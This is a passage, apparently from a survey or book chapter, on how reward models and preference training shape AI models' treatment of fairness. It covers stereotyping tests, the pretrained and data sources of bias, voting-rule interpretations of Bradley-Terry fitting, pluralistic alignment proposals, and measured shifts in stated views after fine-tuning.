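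The five models did well on more general tests of social norms, so these failures do not come from a general inability to apply them. In one test, which did not state the norm, the models scored a person who followed it above one who broke it in 88% to 95% of cases. On pairs of reasonable and unreasonable statements about justice, they were 84% to 91% correct. A reward model can therefore do well on widely shared principles of fairness and still give higher scores to sentences that stereotype women.

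One model, InternLM2-7B, favoured anti-stereotypical answers overall, but it also scored irrelevant sentences above relevant stereotypical ones in 56% of pairs. The other four models did so in 5% to 13% of pairs. If a developer used InternLM2-7B to choose among a chatbot's draft replies, the model might avoid stereotypes partly by choosing irrelevant replies.

Two tests of the same kind of bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-8B showed the strongest gender stereotyping of the five models on StereoSet, but on WinoGender, which changes only the pronouns in sentences about people at work, it favoured neither men nor women. It was also one of the two fairest of the eight reward models compared in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), which concluded that the best performers were also the fairest. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher RewardBench scores were associated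 with less racial and religious stereotyping, but not with less gender stereotyping. A high RewardBench score or a good result on one fairness test therefore does not guarantee that a model is unbiased.

### Where the biases come from

The most obvious source of a reward model's opinions is the people whose judgements went into its training data, and Kumar and colleagues found good evidence that the data matter. Before training on Reddit votes, the pretrained models differed in which of two answers they judged better. Flan-T5 strongly favoured "I am white" over "I am hispanic", while Falcon did the reverse. After the training, the models showed similar patterns, generally favouring "I am a woman" and "I am black". Kumar and colleagues concluded that the biases came mainly from the preference data.

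Even so, the biases may not reflect the voters' opinions. Answers with any identity sentence tended to score higher than answers without one, so Reddit users may have liked comments from people who described their own situation. By contrast, models trained on Anthropic's data, in which a language model wrote the answers, scored answers without an identity sentence highest and tended to score "I am white" above "I am black".

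The choice of prompts can also produce a bias that no rater intended. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had each of ten reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary (up to about 256,000 entries) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Names for some minorities, including Black people, Jews and gay people, systematically scored low. One model scored "blacks" about as low as "killers" and "massacres".

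Few raters are likely to have made that choice. Christian and colleagues suggest that this result may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. If developers collect these comparisons by provoking a model with hateful requests, the names of minority groups will appear mostly in conversations about abuse, often in the answers raters reject. The reward model could then learn to give the names low scores. Gaps in the prompts may also matter. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in common preference datasets, which could partly explain the lower accuracy.

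Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, to keep opinion out of the data as far as they could. They used four datasets of facts and three sizes of pretrained model, and removed the few examples with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Differences in style between true and false statements might explain this for one dataset, but not for the other three. The training data didn't rank political statements, so the lean probably came at least partly from associations in the pretrained model.

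*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence about pretrained models. It compares how ten reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, scored words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". In answers about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. They also ranked words about fairness higher, but the two groups did not clearly differ on fairness words when the question was about the worst thing ever.

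The same difference was already present in the pretrained models. To show this, the researchers reversed the formula for the best model under the training penalty. If that model multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), then the score is:

score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Researchers can calculate the reward scores that would turn any language model into another. Christian and colleagues did this for a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, calculating the scores that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model and giving more weight to words that either was likely to use. "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,000 entries, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

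To test whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of it. In a further experiment, even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two. A large gap also remained between reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserved more of the pretrained model.

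These findings seem to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the data are to blame, but the two can be reconciled. Reddit votes may contain a strong and consistent signal about comments in which people describe themselves, so every pretrained model learns it. Ordinary preference data probably contain much less signal about freedom and love, so more of the original difference remains. Most norms of fairness seem closer to freedom and love in this respect, since they come up in so few comparisons. Stereotyping partly fits this account. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a model's pretrained family predicted racial and religious stereotyping better than its benchmark score did, but whether a model favoured male or female pronouns seemed to vary from one training run to the next.

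So a reward model's scores reflect the pretrained model it was built from as well as its raters. Two developers could buy identical comparisons from the same people and still get different scores because they started from different pretrained models. Hiring a more representative group of raters would not remove the pretrained model's influence, particularly on subjects that the comparisons rarely cover. The pretrained model's norms can also reach the final language model by a second route, because the penalty for straying from the reference model preserves some of them.

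### From scores to behaviour

These tests also don't closely match how people apply norms of fairness. Chatbots don't normally answer with a single word or a survey option such as "strongly agree". Someone can reject the idea that Arabs are terrorists without thinking that an Arab man is probably a pacifist. Nearly all of the material is in English, and much of it reflects American categories and disputes.

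Small changes in prompt format can change the results a great deal. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had one large model score pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, and it got 39% right with their standard prompt but more than 99% with a prompt that explained the task. When they explicitly told InternLM2-7B to continue the text, it stopped favouring irrelevant sentences and began to lean towards stereotypes, as the other four models did. A single percentage from one of these tests is therefore weak evidence, though a pattern that holds across several formats is more reliable. The gender result on StereoSet held in most models when the instruction changed.

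We cannot predict how biased a trained model will be from a biased score alone, even if we measure the score accurately. Training compares only answers that the language model produces, so a high score for an insult has no effect if the model never produces the insult. The effect also depends on the strength of the penalty, β. If one answer scores 0.15 above another for no good reason, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 1.2 when β is 1 and by about 4.5 when β is 0.1.

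Demir and colleagues followed the effect through training. They first fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people. The resulting model treated the paired prompts alike but was not very helpful. A thousand steps of ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but also widened the gap between groups in a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The best of several corrections they tried scored both groups' answers under the same prompt and pushed the averages together. The corrections slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generation, where optimising pictures for a reward model's score changed the apparent race and gender of the people in them.

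## How disagreement among raters becomes one score

A reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who asked for it or which raters liked it. When raters disagree, fitting that score also decides whose judgement prevails, much as a method of counting votes decides an election. Developers seldom describe it this way, because the usual reading of the Bradley-Terry formula is that all raters are trying to judge the same underlying quality and sometimes get it wrong. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this reading treats raters as interchangeable and dissenting judgements as noise. That is reasonable when raters are checking a recipe for mistakes, but much less so when they are judging what family members owe each other, because two careful people can disagree about that permanently.

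### A vote that nobody called

Suppose a user asks how three siblings should divide their mother's estate when one of them cared for her for ten years. Answer A recommends equal shares, B recommends a somewhat larger share for the carer, and C recommends leaving the carer everything. Sixty percent of the raters care most about equality and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% think the care deserves a reward and rank them B, C, A.

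| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Raters who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% |
| A and C | 60% | 40% |
| B and C | 100% | 0% |

A beats each of the other answers by a clear majority, so A wins under majority rule. But if the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, about 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. More data would not correct this mistake, because no three scores can reproduce all three rows of the table.

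B comes first because, in the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score. B has 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 wins, A has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and C has 0.4. B's total is higher than A's because B wins every comparison with C, while A loses to C 40% of the time.

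Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 18th-century France. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. A hundred of these raters would give B 140 points, A 120 and C 40. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference training follows the Borda count whenever something that affects raters' choices, such as who they are, is missing from the reward model's input. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so it only approximates the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the arithmetic to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

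There is a reasonable case for the Borda count. In the example, 40% of raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so a family mediator might well suggest B. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broad acceptability over narrow majority support, and cite the standard criticism that it also favours bland options over distinctive ones. But the winner also depends on details of data collection that have nothing to do with anyone's opinion, which seems harder to defend. The raters in the next table have the same rankings as before.

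| What the developer does | Top answer |
|---|---|
| Collects equally many comparisons of each pair | B |
| Collects three times as many comparisons of A with B as of the other pairs | A |
| Leaves C out | A |
| Includes four rewordings of A, with equally many comparisons of each pair | A |
| Has several raters judge each pair and trains only on the majority's choice | A |

In the second case, A overtakes B once raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either of the other pairs. In the third case, including C lifts B above A, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B.

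The fourth case could easily arise by accident, because the answers come from a language model, which may express one view in many wordings. With four versions of A, each has 2.7 wins (half of its comparisons with the other three versions, plus 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C), while B has 2.6. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that provably limits the effect of near-duplicates by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours. However, the developer has to decide how to measure closeness, and by some measures two answers that differ only in the word "not" are close.

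Training only on the majority's choice produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers take majority votes to remove noise. For the siblings' question, this apparently technical step would replace the compromise with equal shares. Developers cannot take a majority vote on comparisons that only one person judged, as was the case for most of the comparisons OpenAI collected for InstructGPT.

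Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of the equality-minded raters claimed to prefer C to B, B would lose enough wins for A to come first. Contract raters probably have little reason to try this, since they rarely know what the others chose, but an organised group of chatbot users clicking thumbs-down buttons might have more reason to.

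### How strongly people care

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. As an invented example, suppose that 80 out of 100 students each lose one unit of benefit from the distraction and the other 20 each gain ten. Including the information produces a net benefit of 120 units, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons.

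Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues explain why this is intuitive when each person makes only one comparison. If half of the raters choose each answer, they may all be nearly indifferent or split into two camps with strong opposing views, and the records would look the same. If people's preferences are structured in certain ways, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart, provided that the developer records which judgements came from the same person.

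For many everyday prompts, this loss of information may not matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that preference training does rank answers by average benefit if raters' opinions vary in the same random way around every answer. That is plausible when raters compare two explanations of photosynthesis, but not when one answer divides people sharply and the other leaves nearly everyone mildly content, as often happens with questions of fairness. Counting how strongly raters feel is also risky, because it gives the most influence to those who have, or claim to have, the most extreme preferences.

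### How optimisation removes minority answers

After the fit, training the language model on the scores can remove even the disagreement that the scores preserved. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers and 40% prefer the other, the score gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Under the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the odds of the majority's answer over the other by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty weight. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the new odds are 1.5^(1/β).

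With β at 1, the trained model gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the preferred answer about 98% of the time. With no penalty, it always gives the preferred answer, even if the raters split only 51 to 49.

Optimisation amplifies whichever answer the voting rule ranks first, which is not necessarily the majority's first choice. In the siblings' example, if the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 1, the trained model would give answer B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises B to about 95% and cuts A to about 5%, although 60% of raters rank A first.

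Strong optimisation also affects how a model tracks changes in opinion, hiding a change until opinion is close to evenly split and then exaggerating it. The score gaps calculated earlier from Gallup's polls on same-sex marriage were 0.93 for 2022 and 0.71 for 2026. With β at 1 and an even reference model, the opposing answer's share would rise from 28% to 33%, much as it did among the public. With the stronger optimisation of β at 0.1, it would rise only from about one answer in 11,000 to one in 1,200.

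In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues examined another way an opinion can be lost. The trained model matches the reward model's predictions only if β is 1 and the reference model is evenly balanced. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and raters prefer it by 60 to 40, then with β at 1 the trained model gives it only 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, and it can happen to the majority's preferred answer as well as the minority's. Others use the term more broadly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), for example, applies it to training without a penalty, when the model ends up giving only the top-scoring answer. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by changing β, since a weak penalty amplifies small majorities and a strong one preserves the reference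 model's imbalances.

To find out how common such imbalances are, Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of answers with two small language models. The reference model often made one answer almost infinitely more likely than the other, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. Length may partly explain the imbalance, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text grows. These results probably overstate the problem for norms. The same view of inheritance can appear in thousands of wordings, so a huge imbalance between two texts need not mean a huge imbalance between the views they express.

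Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. They proved that the best model under this bonus matches the reward model's predictions. The pure version damaged the writing: on a standard measure of how unnatural text is, one model scored over 2,300, against about 7 with ordinary training. They therefore applied the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. By their own measure, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. But even a model that matched the reward model perfectly would not match the raters. In the siblings example, it would recommend C 11% of the time, although every rater prefers B.

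### What social choice theory proves

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use it to choose a rule for combining feedback, instead of accepting the one implied by a statistical formula. The field's best-known result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent group ranking, and puts A above B if everyone does. He also wanted the group's ranking of A against B to depend only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that, with three or more options, the only such rule is dictatorship, where one person's ranking always prevails.

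Conitzer and colleagues take the theorem's general lesson to be that any acceptable rule has to relax the last condition, as the Borda count does when C's presence changes the order of A and B. That leaves many rules to choose from, and the choice can change the result. In their example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices) and a third established method each pick a different winner.

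Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward models against two conditions. The first is unanimity: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. The second is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the model should produce that ranking. In the siblings' example, the fit violates the second condition because majorities support the order A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C.

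The violation of unanimity is more surprising, because the Borda count never violates it. It happens because a real reward model can't set each answer's score independently. Ge and colleagues studied models that compute a score as a weighted sum of an answer's features, so changing one weight changes many scores. They constructed three pairs of nearly identical answers. A majority and a minority of raters ranked the answers in nearly opposite orders, but everyone agreed on which answer in one of the pairs was better. The weights that best fitted the large disagreements put that pair in the wrong order. This happens with any of the usual measures of fit, including Bradley-Terry, even when the developer has every rater's complete ranking.

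The result shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. The proof also treats the features as fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended it to richer models. Ge and colleagues designed an alternative that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that the model can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority. The developer has to know, or estimate by sampling, which answer the majority prefers in every pair and where raters are unanimous. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presented a practical algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than Bradley-Terry on artificial and real data.

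A third group of results concerns average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry formula based on their own values. A parameter, here called sharpness, sets how reliably users pick the answer worth more to them. At a sharpness of 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but when two answers differ by only 0.1, the user picks the better one 62% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average the method achieves, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest.

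If each user supplies one comparison, no method can keep distortion below roughly half the sharpness. At a sharpness of 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average. RLHF without a penalty does worse, with a distortion at least about equal to the sharpness when sharpness is high. When the trained model also has to stay close to a reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with sharpness, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, as when a developer pairs cautious answers with bold ones. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

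Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, about half the sharpness, with or without a reference model. It searches for a mixture of answers that raters would prefer to any rival mixture at least half the time, and it does not compute scores. This handles cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by giving each answer some of the time.

These are worst-case guarantees about an average, and typical populations may do much better under every method. A method can also achieve a good average while ignoring a minority. In the siblings' example, Nash learning without a penalty would always recommend equal shares (A), because A beats both alternatives, and 40% of raters would get their last choice every time. The theorem supports Nash learning for a developer who wants to protect average satisfaction, but people can reasonably disagree about whether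 that is fair.

### Rules that someone would have to choose

The most direct reform is to make aggregation visible. Conitzer and colleagues propose that several raters rank the same answers, that the developer combine their rankings using a voting rule it has named, and that the reward model be trained on the combined ranking. Ten raters per prompt would cost about ten times as much as one. The developer would still have to choose the rule and the raters, but outsiders could see those choices.

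*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise whichever group's average score is lowest. Suppose the equality-minded raters' model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, while the others' model scores them at 0, 2 and 1. The best policy recommends B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, which gives both groups an average of 1.33. The method ignores group size, so the second group would have the same influence if it contained 4% of raters instead of 40%.

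In a small experiment, a model trained on two preferences, one for positive text and one for concise text, satisfied both. Those preferences are compatible, since a sentence can be cheerful and short, but preferences about fairness can conflict. For example, an estate can't be divided equally among three siblings and also go mostly to one of them.

The groups' scores are also hard to compare. Since only differences between a model's scores matter, the second group's model would work just as well with 10 added to every score. The first group would then be the worst off in every case, and the language model would always recommend A. Someone has to decide how to put the scores on a common scale, as well as how to divide the raters into groups. Giving all the weight to the worst-off group is only one option. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general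 formula that orders people from worst off to best off and gives each position a weight. Equal weights mean maximising the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives the maxmin rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models for cases where a developer may not know that raters disagree. These models give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs an average and a spread, and training adjusts both to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wide spread. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness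 alone, 77% on harmlessness alone, and 53% on the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data indicates that the model detected the hidden conflict.

They then ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate, the score that an answer would exceed 99% of the time. They tested this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, while the better of two pessimistic models did so for 13%. That pessimistic model judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

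Pessimism makes sense when the risk is a dangerous reply. It is more questionable for contested norms, because it lowers the score of any answer that a substantial group dislikes and so tends to favour evasive answers. The experiment also used two sets of instructions, which probably conflict more systematically than individual people do. From a wide spread, the developer can learn that raters disagree about an answer, but not who disagrees or whose view should prevail.

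Jury learning makes that last choice explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Jury Learning* (2022) for classification tasks, where a system must reach a verdict on each item. The developer first allots the seats on a jury to people with particular characteristics. A model trained on individual raters' past labels predicts how each rater would judge a new item. The system then draws many juries that fit the seat allocation, averages the predicted judgements within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

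Different juries can reach different verdicts on the same item, and anyone can inspect a jury's composition. To choose the jurors, the developer needs to know who gave each label and enough about those people, which raises costs and privacy concerns. The characteristics used to choose jurors also have to be relevant, and the results of Sap and colleagues suggest that ethnicity often would not be. The jurors' votes are predictions based on labels that real raters gave earlier, so if those raters change their views, the predictions will still reflect their old ones.

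Other proposals question whether a model should settle on one answer at all. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect many views:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. The siblings would read the case for equal shares and the case for rewarding care.
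- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks for it, such as that of a religious tradition.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. One family in the example would hear A and another B, in proportions of 60 to 40.

Overton pluralism is probably the easiest form of pluralism to combine with existing training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long answers often include several perspectives already, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give such answers with RLHF. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that judgment changes with society's norms. A model that listed every view acceptable in 1996 would give a noticeably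 different answer about same-sex marriage from one that listed every view acceptable today. Covering several views also doesn't help when a user needs a decision, such as whether a moderator should remove a post.

Steerable pluralism leaves the choice to the user or the company deploying the model, and depends on the model representing a group's opinions accurately. Elle's attempts to steer reward models towards particular groups' opinions mostly failed. Distributional pluralism follows public opinion most directly, since a shift in opinion from 60:40 to 50:50 would produce the same shift in the model's answers. However, someone must choose which population to match, and the answer an individual user gets depends on chance, which seems acceptable for a survey simulation but strange for personal advice.

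Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require sorting raters into groups first. It fits a small set of weighted reward models that together reproduce how often raters choose each answer. For the siblings, two models would be enough, one ranking the answers A, B, C with a weight of 60% and the other ranking them B, C, A with a weight of 40%. The weights would come from the data, so they would reflect only the people the developer had recruited. The developer would also have to decide whether users see one model's answer at random, all the answers together, or the answer that best fits their stated views.

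The last alternative changes what raters judge. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that on controversial topics a model should aim for maximum equal approval. The developer surveys people on each side and asks whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. People can say yes even if they disagree with the rest of the answer. The developer then compares answers by the level of approval that every side reaches, and chooses the one where that level is highest. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, and 65% of each side approve of a second, Stray's rule selects the second.

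*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested this idea in a large human evaluation. Answers that included arguments from both sides most often performed best. The paper's formal definition discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other, then selects the most evenly balanced of the rest. Strict balance can greatly lower one side's approval for little gain on the other. For example, the definition selects an answer with 71% approval from each side over one with 95% from one side and 70% from the other.

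Stray presents the rule as a default for when nothing more specific settles the matter, which presumably leaves developers free to treat some questions as closed. They would have to decide which questions those are and who counts as a side. Because the rule gives each side equal weight whatever its size, the model's answer would change when people on either side changed their minds about what counts as a fair account of their view, but not when people moved from one side to the other. American support for same-sex marriage more than doubled between 1996 and 2022, but a model trained for maximum equal approval could have given much the same answer in both years.

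## What training changes in the model's answers about fairness

The rule for combining raters' judgements matters only if preference training changes what a model tells people about contested questions. Much of the early evidence comes from comparing finished chatbots with pretrained models, which can't separate the effect of preference training from everything else the developer did in between. A better test measures one model's answers after each stage of training.

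### Where stated views come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on four small open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They took 550 questions from conversations in the PRISM dataset, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, the death penalty and gender equality. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

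Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. The researchers used two public datasets: WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, for which an older OpenAI model wrote most of the tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

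In both cases the model picked up the slant of its examples. About 72% of the WildChat examples on these topics were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Refusals counted as neutral, and GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 62% of a sample of 500 neutral examples. Both datasets are usually used to teach a model to follow instructions. Nobody compiled them to teach views about immigration, but the model also learns the views in the answers.

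Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard sets of preference comparisons, Anthropic's and UltraFeedback. They tried three algorithms: PPO, the reinforcement learning method OpenAI used for InstructGPT; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

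Training on UltraFeedback with DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 7 percentage points on abortion, 2 on immigration and 1 on climate action, but it also moved about a tenth of the answers on immigration and climate action from neutral to opposed. For the same three topics, the increases in support were 5, 11 and 20 points with PPO, and 11, 18 and 27 with SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of standard preference data as minimal. That seems to understate a change of 27 points, although most of the stances set by fine-tuning persisted.

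This is probably because the two answers in a comparison usually took much the same stance. When the researchers classified both answers in each pair, they found that most pairs differed in length, tone or style but hardly at all in the views they expressed. If both answers favour immigration and a rater prefers the better-organised one, the model learns about organisation rather than immigration. The finding fits what Zhang and colleagues found about models whose answers all lean the same way.

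To test preference training on answers that clearly differ, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table gives the results for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the probability of the preferred stance.

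| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, support | +4 | +42 | +33 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, oppose | 0 | +61 | −1 |

Training on the same preferences produced a model that nearly always opposed abortion, or one that hardly changed, depending on the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' formulas. In their account, PPO's penalty holds the model near its starting point, SimPO stops early, and DPO amplifies views the model already leans towards but moves it only partway towards others. Their explanation of DPO fits the immigration results better than the abortion results, where DPO added 90 points to a stance the model had rarely taken.

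Some of the gap may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The researchers used settings that earlier work had recommended for each algorithm, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. The penalty alone probably can't explain why PPO had so little effect. The researchers set β at 0.05, so under the exact solution given earlier, a score gap of 1 would multiply the odds of the better answer by e^20, or about 485 million. Training must have stopped far short of that solution, or else the reward model hardly distinguished between the language model's answers.

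PPO also had a much larger effect when it started from the Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca. When the data rewarded opposing answers, it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and opposition to gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 39. PPO may have less effect on a model that mostly declines to take sides because that model produces few opinionated answers to reward. These figures need some caution because the paper reports identical ones for a Qwen model, which looks like a copying error.

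All this counts against the simple account that raters teach a model what is fair. In the standard setup, the models had already learned a stance from their fine-tuning examples, and the answers the raters then compared were too similar to give them much of a choice. Some raters' norms may still have reached the models indirectly, because OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-3.5, which then generated WildChat's answers. But a developer who wants to know whose views on immigration its model learned should probably look first at who or what wrote the example answers.

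This finding is less certain for commercial models. The models in this experiment had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A developer with a written guideline on a contested topic can also supply the missing contrast by commissioning comparisons in which one answer follows the guideline and the other breaks it. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues on the safety properties of Google's Gemini as evidence that fine-tuning is important more broadly.

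### InstructGPT's scores for bias

A model's stance on immigration differs from how it treats an immigrant, and early research mostly studied treatment. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as the pronoun in WinoGender's sentences or, in an example from CrowS-Pairs, whether a hard worker is called Carl or Jerome.

The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly a model divided its probability between the two sentences. A model with no preference scores 1, and one certain of either sentence scores 0. A steady preference of 79% to 21% gives about 0.74, and 89% to 11% gives about 0.50. These are the scores of the largest models, with and without an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased.

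| Model | WinoGender | WinoGender, with instruction | CrowS-Pairs | CrowS-Pairs, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.410 | 0.362 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.503 | 0.479 | 0.241 | 0.204 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.618 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.270 |
| InstructGPT | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.413 | 0.243 |

Without the instruction, InstructGPT scored almost exactly the same as GPT-3. Unlike for the model in the row above, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to stop it from getting worse at other tasks. This also seems to have restored GPT-3's balance between the sentences. With the instruction, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3, and a lower score counts as more biased.

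Entropy is a poor measure of fairness because a model scores 0 whether it always prefers the sentence that fits the stereotype or always prefers the one that goes against it. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and suspected that instructions simply made their models more certain. The table also doesn't show which stage of training had which effect, because the supervised model in the second row was trained on its examples 16 times, while the reinforcement learning models started from a version trained on them only twice.

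InstructGPT's toxicity scores are easier to interpret. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them unpleasant, and scored the continuations with Perspective API (higher is more toxic). With no instruction, InstructGPT scored 0.234 and GPT-3 scored 0.231. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language (0.196 against 0.233), and much higher when it asked for biased and offensive language (0.400 against 0.285).

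Training had made the model follow instructions more closely, and its treatment of people now depended more on what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the model, describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. It also concedes that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target. OpenAI thought a minority group's preferences should count for more when a text disproportionately affects that group.

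### Telling a model to be fair

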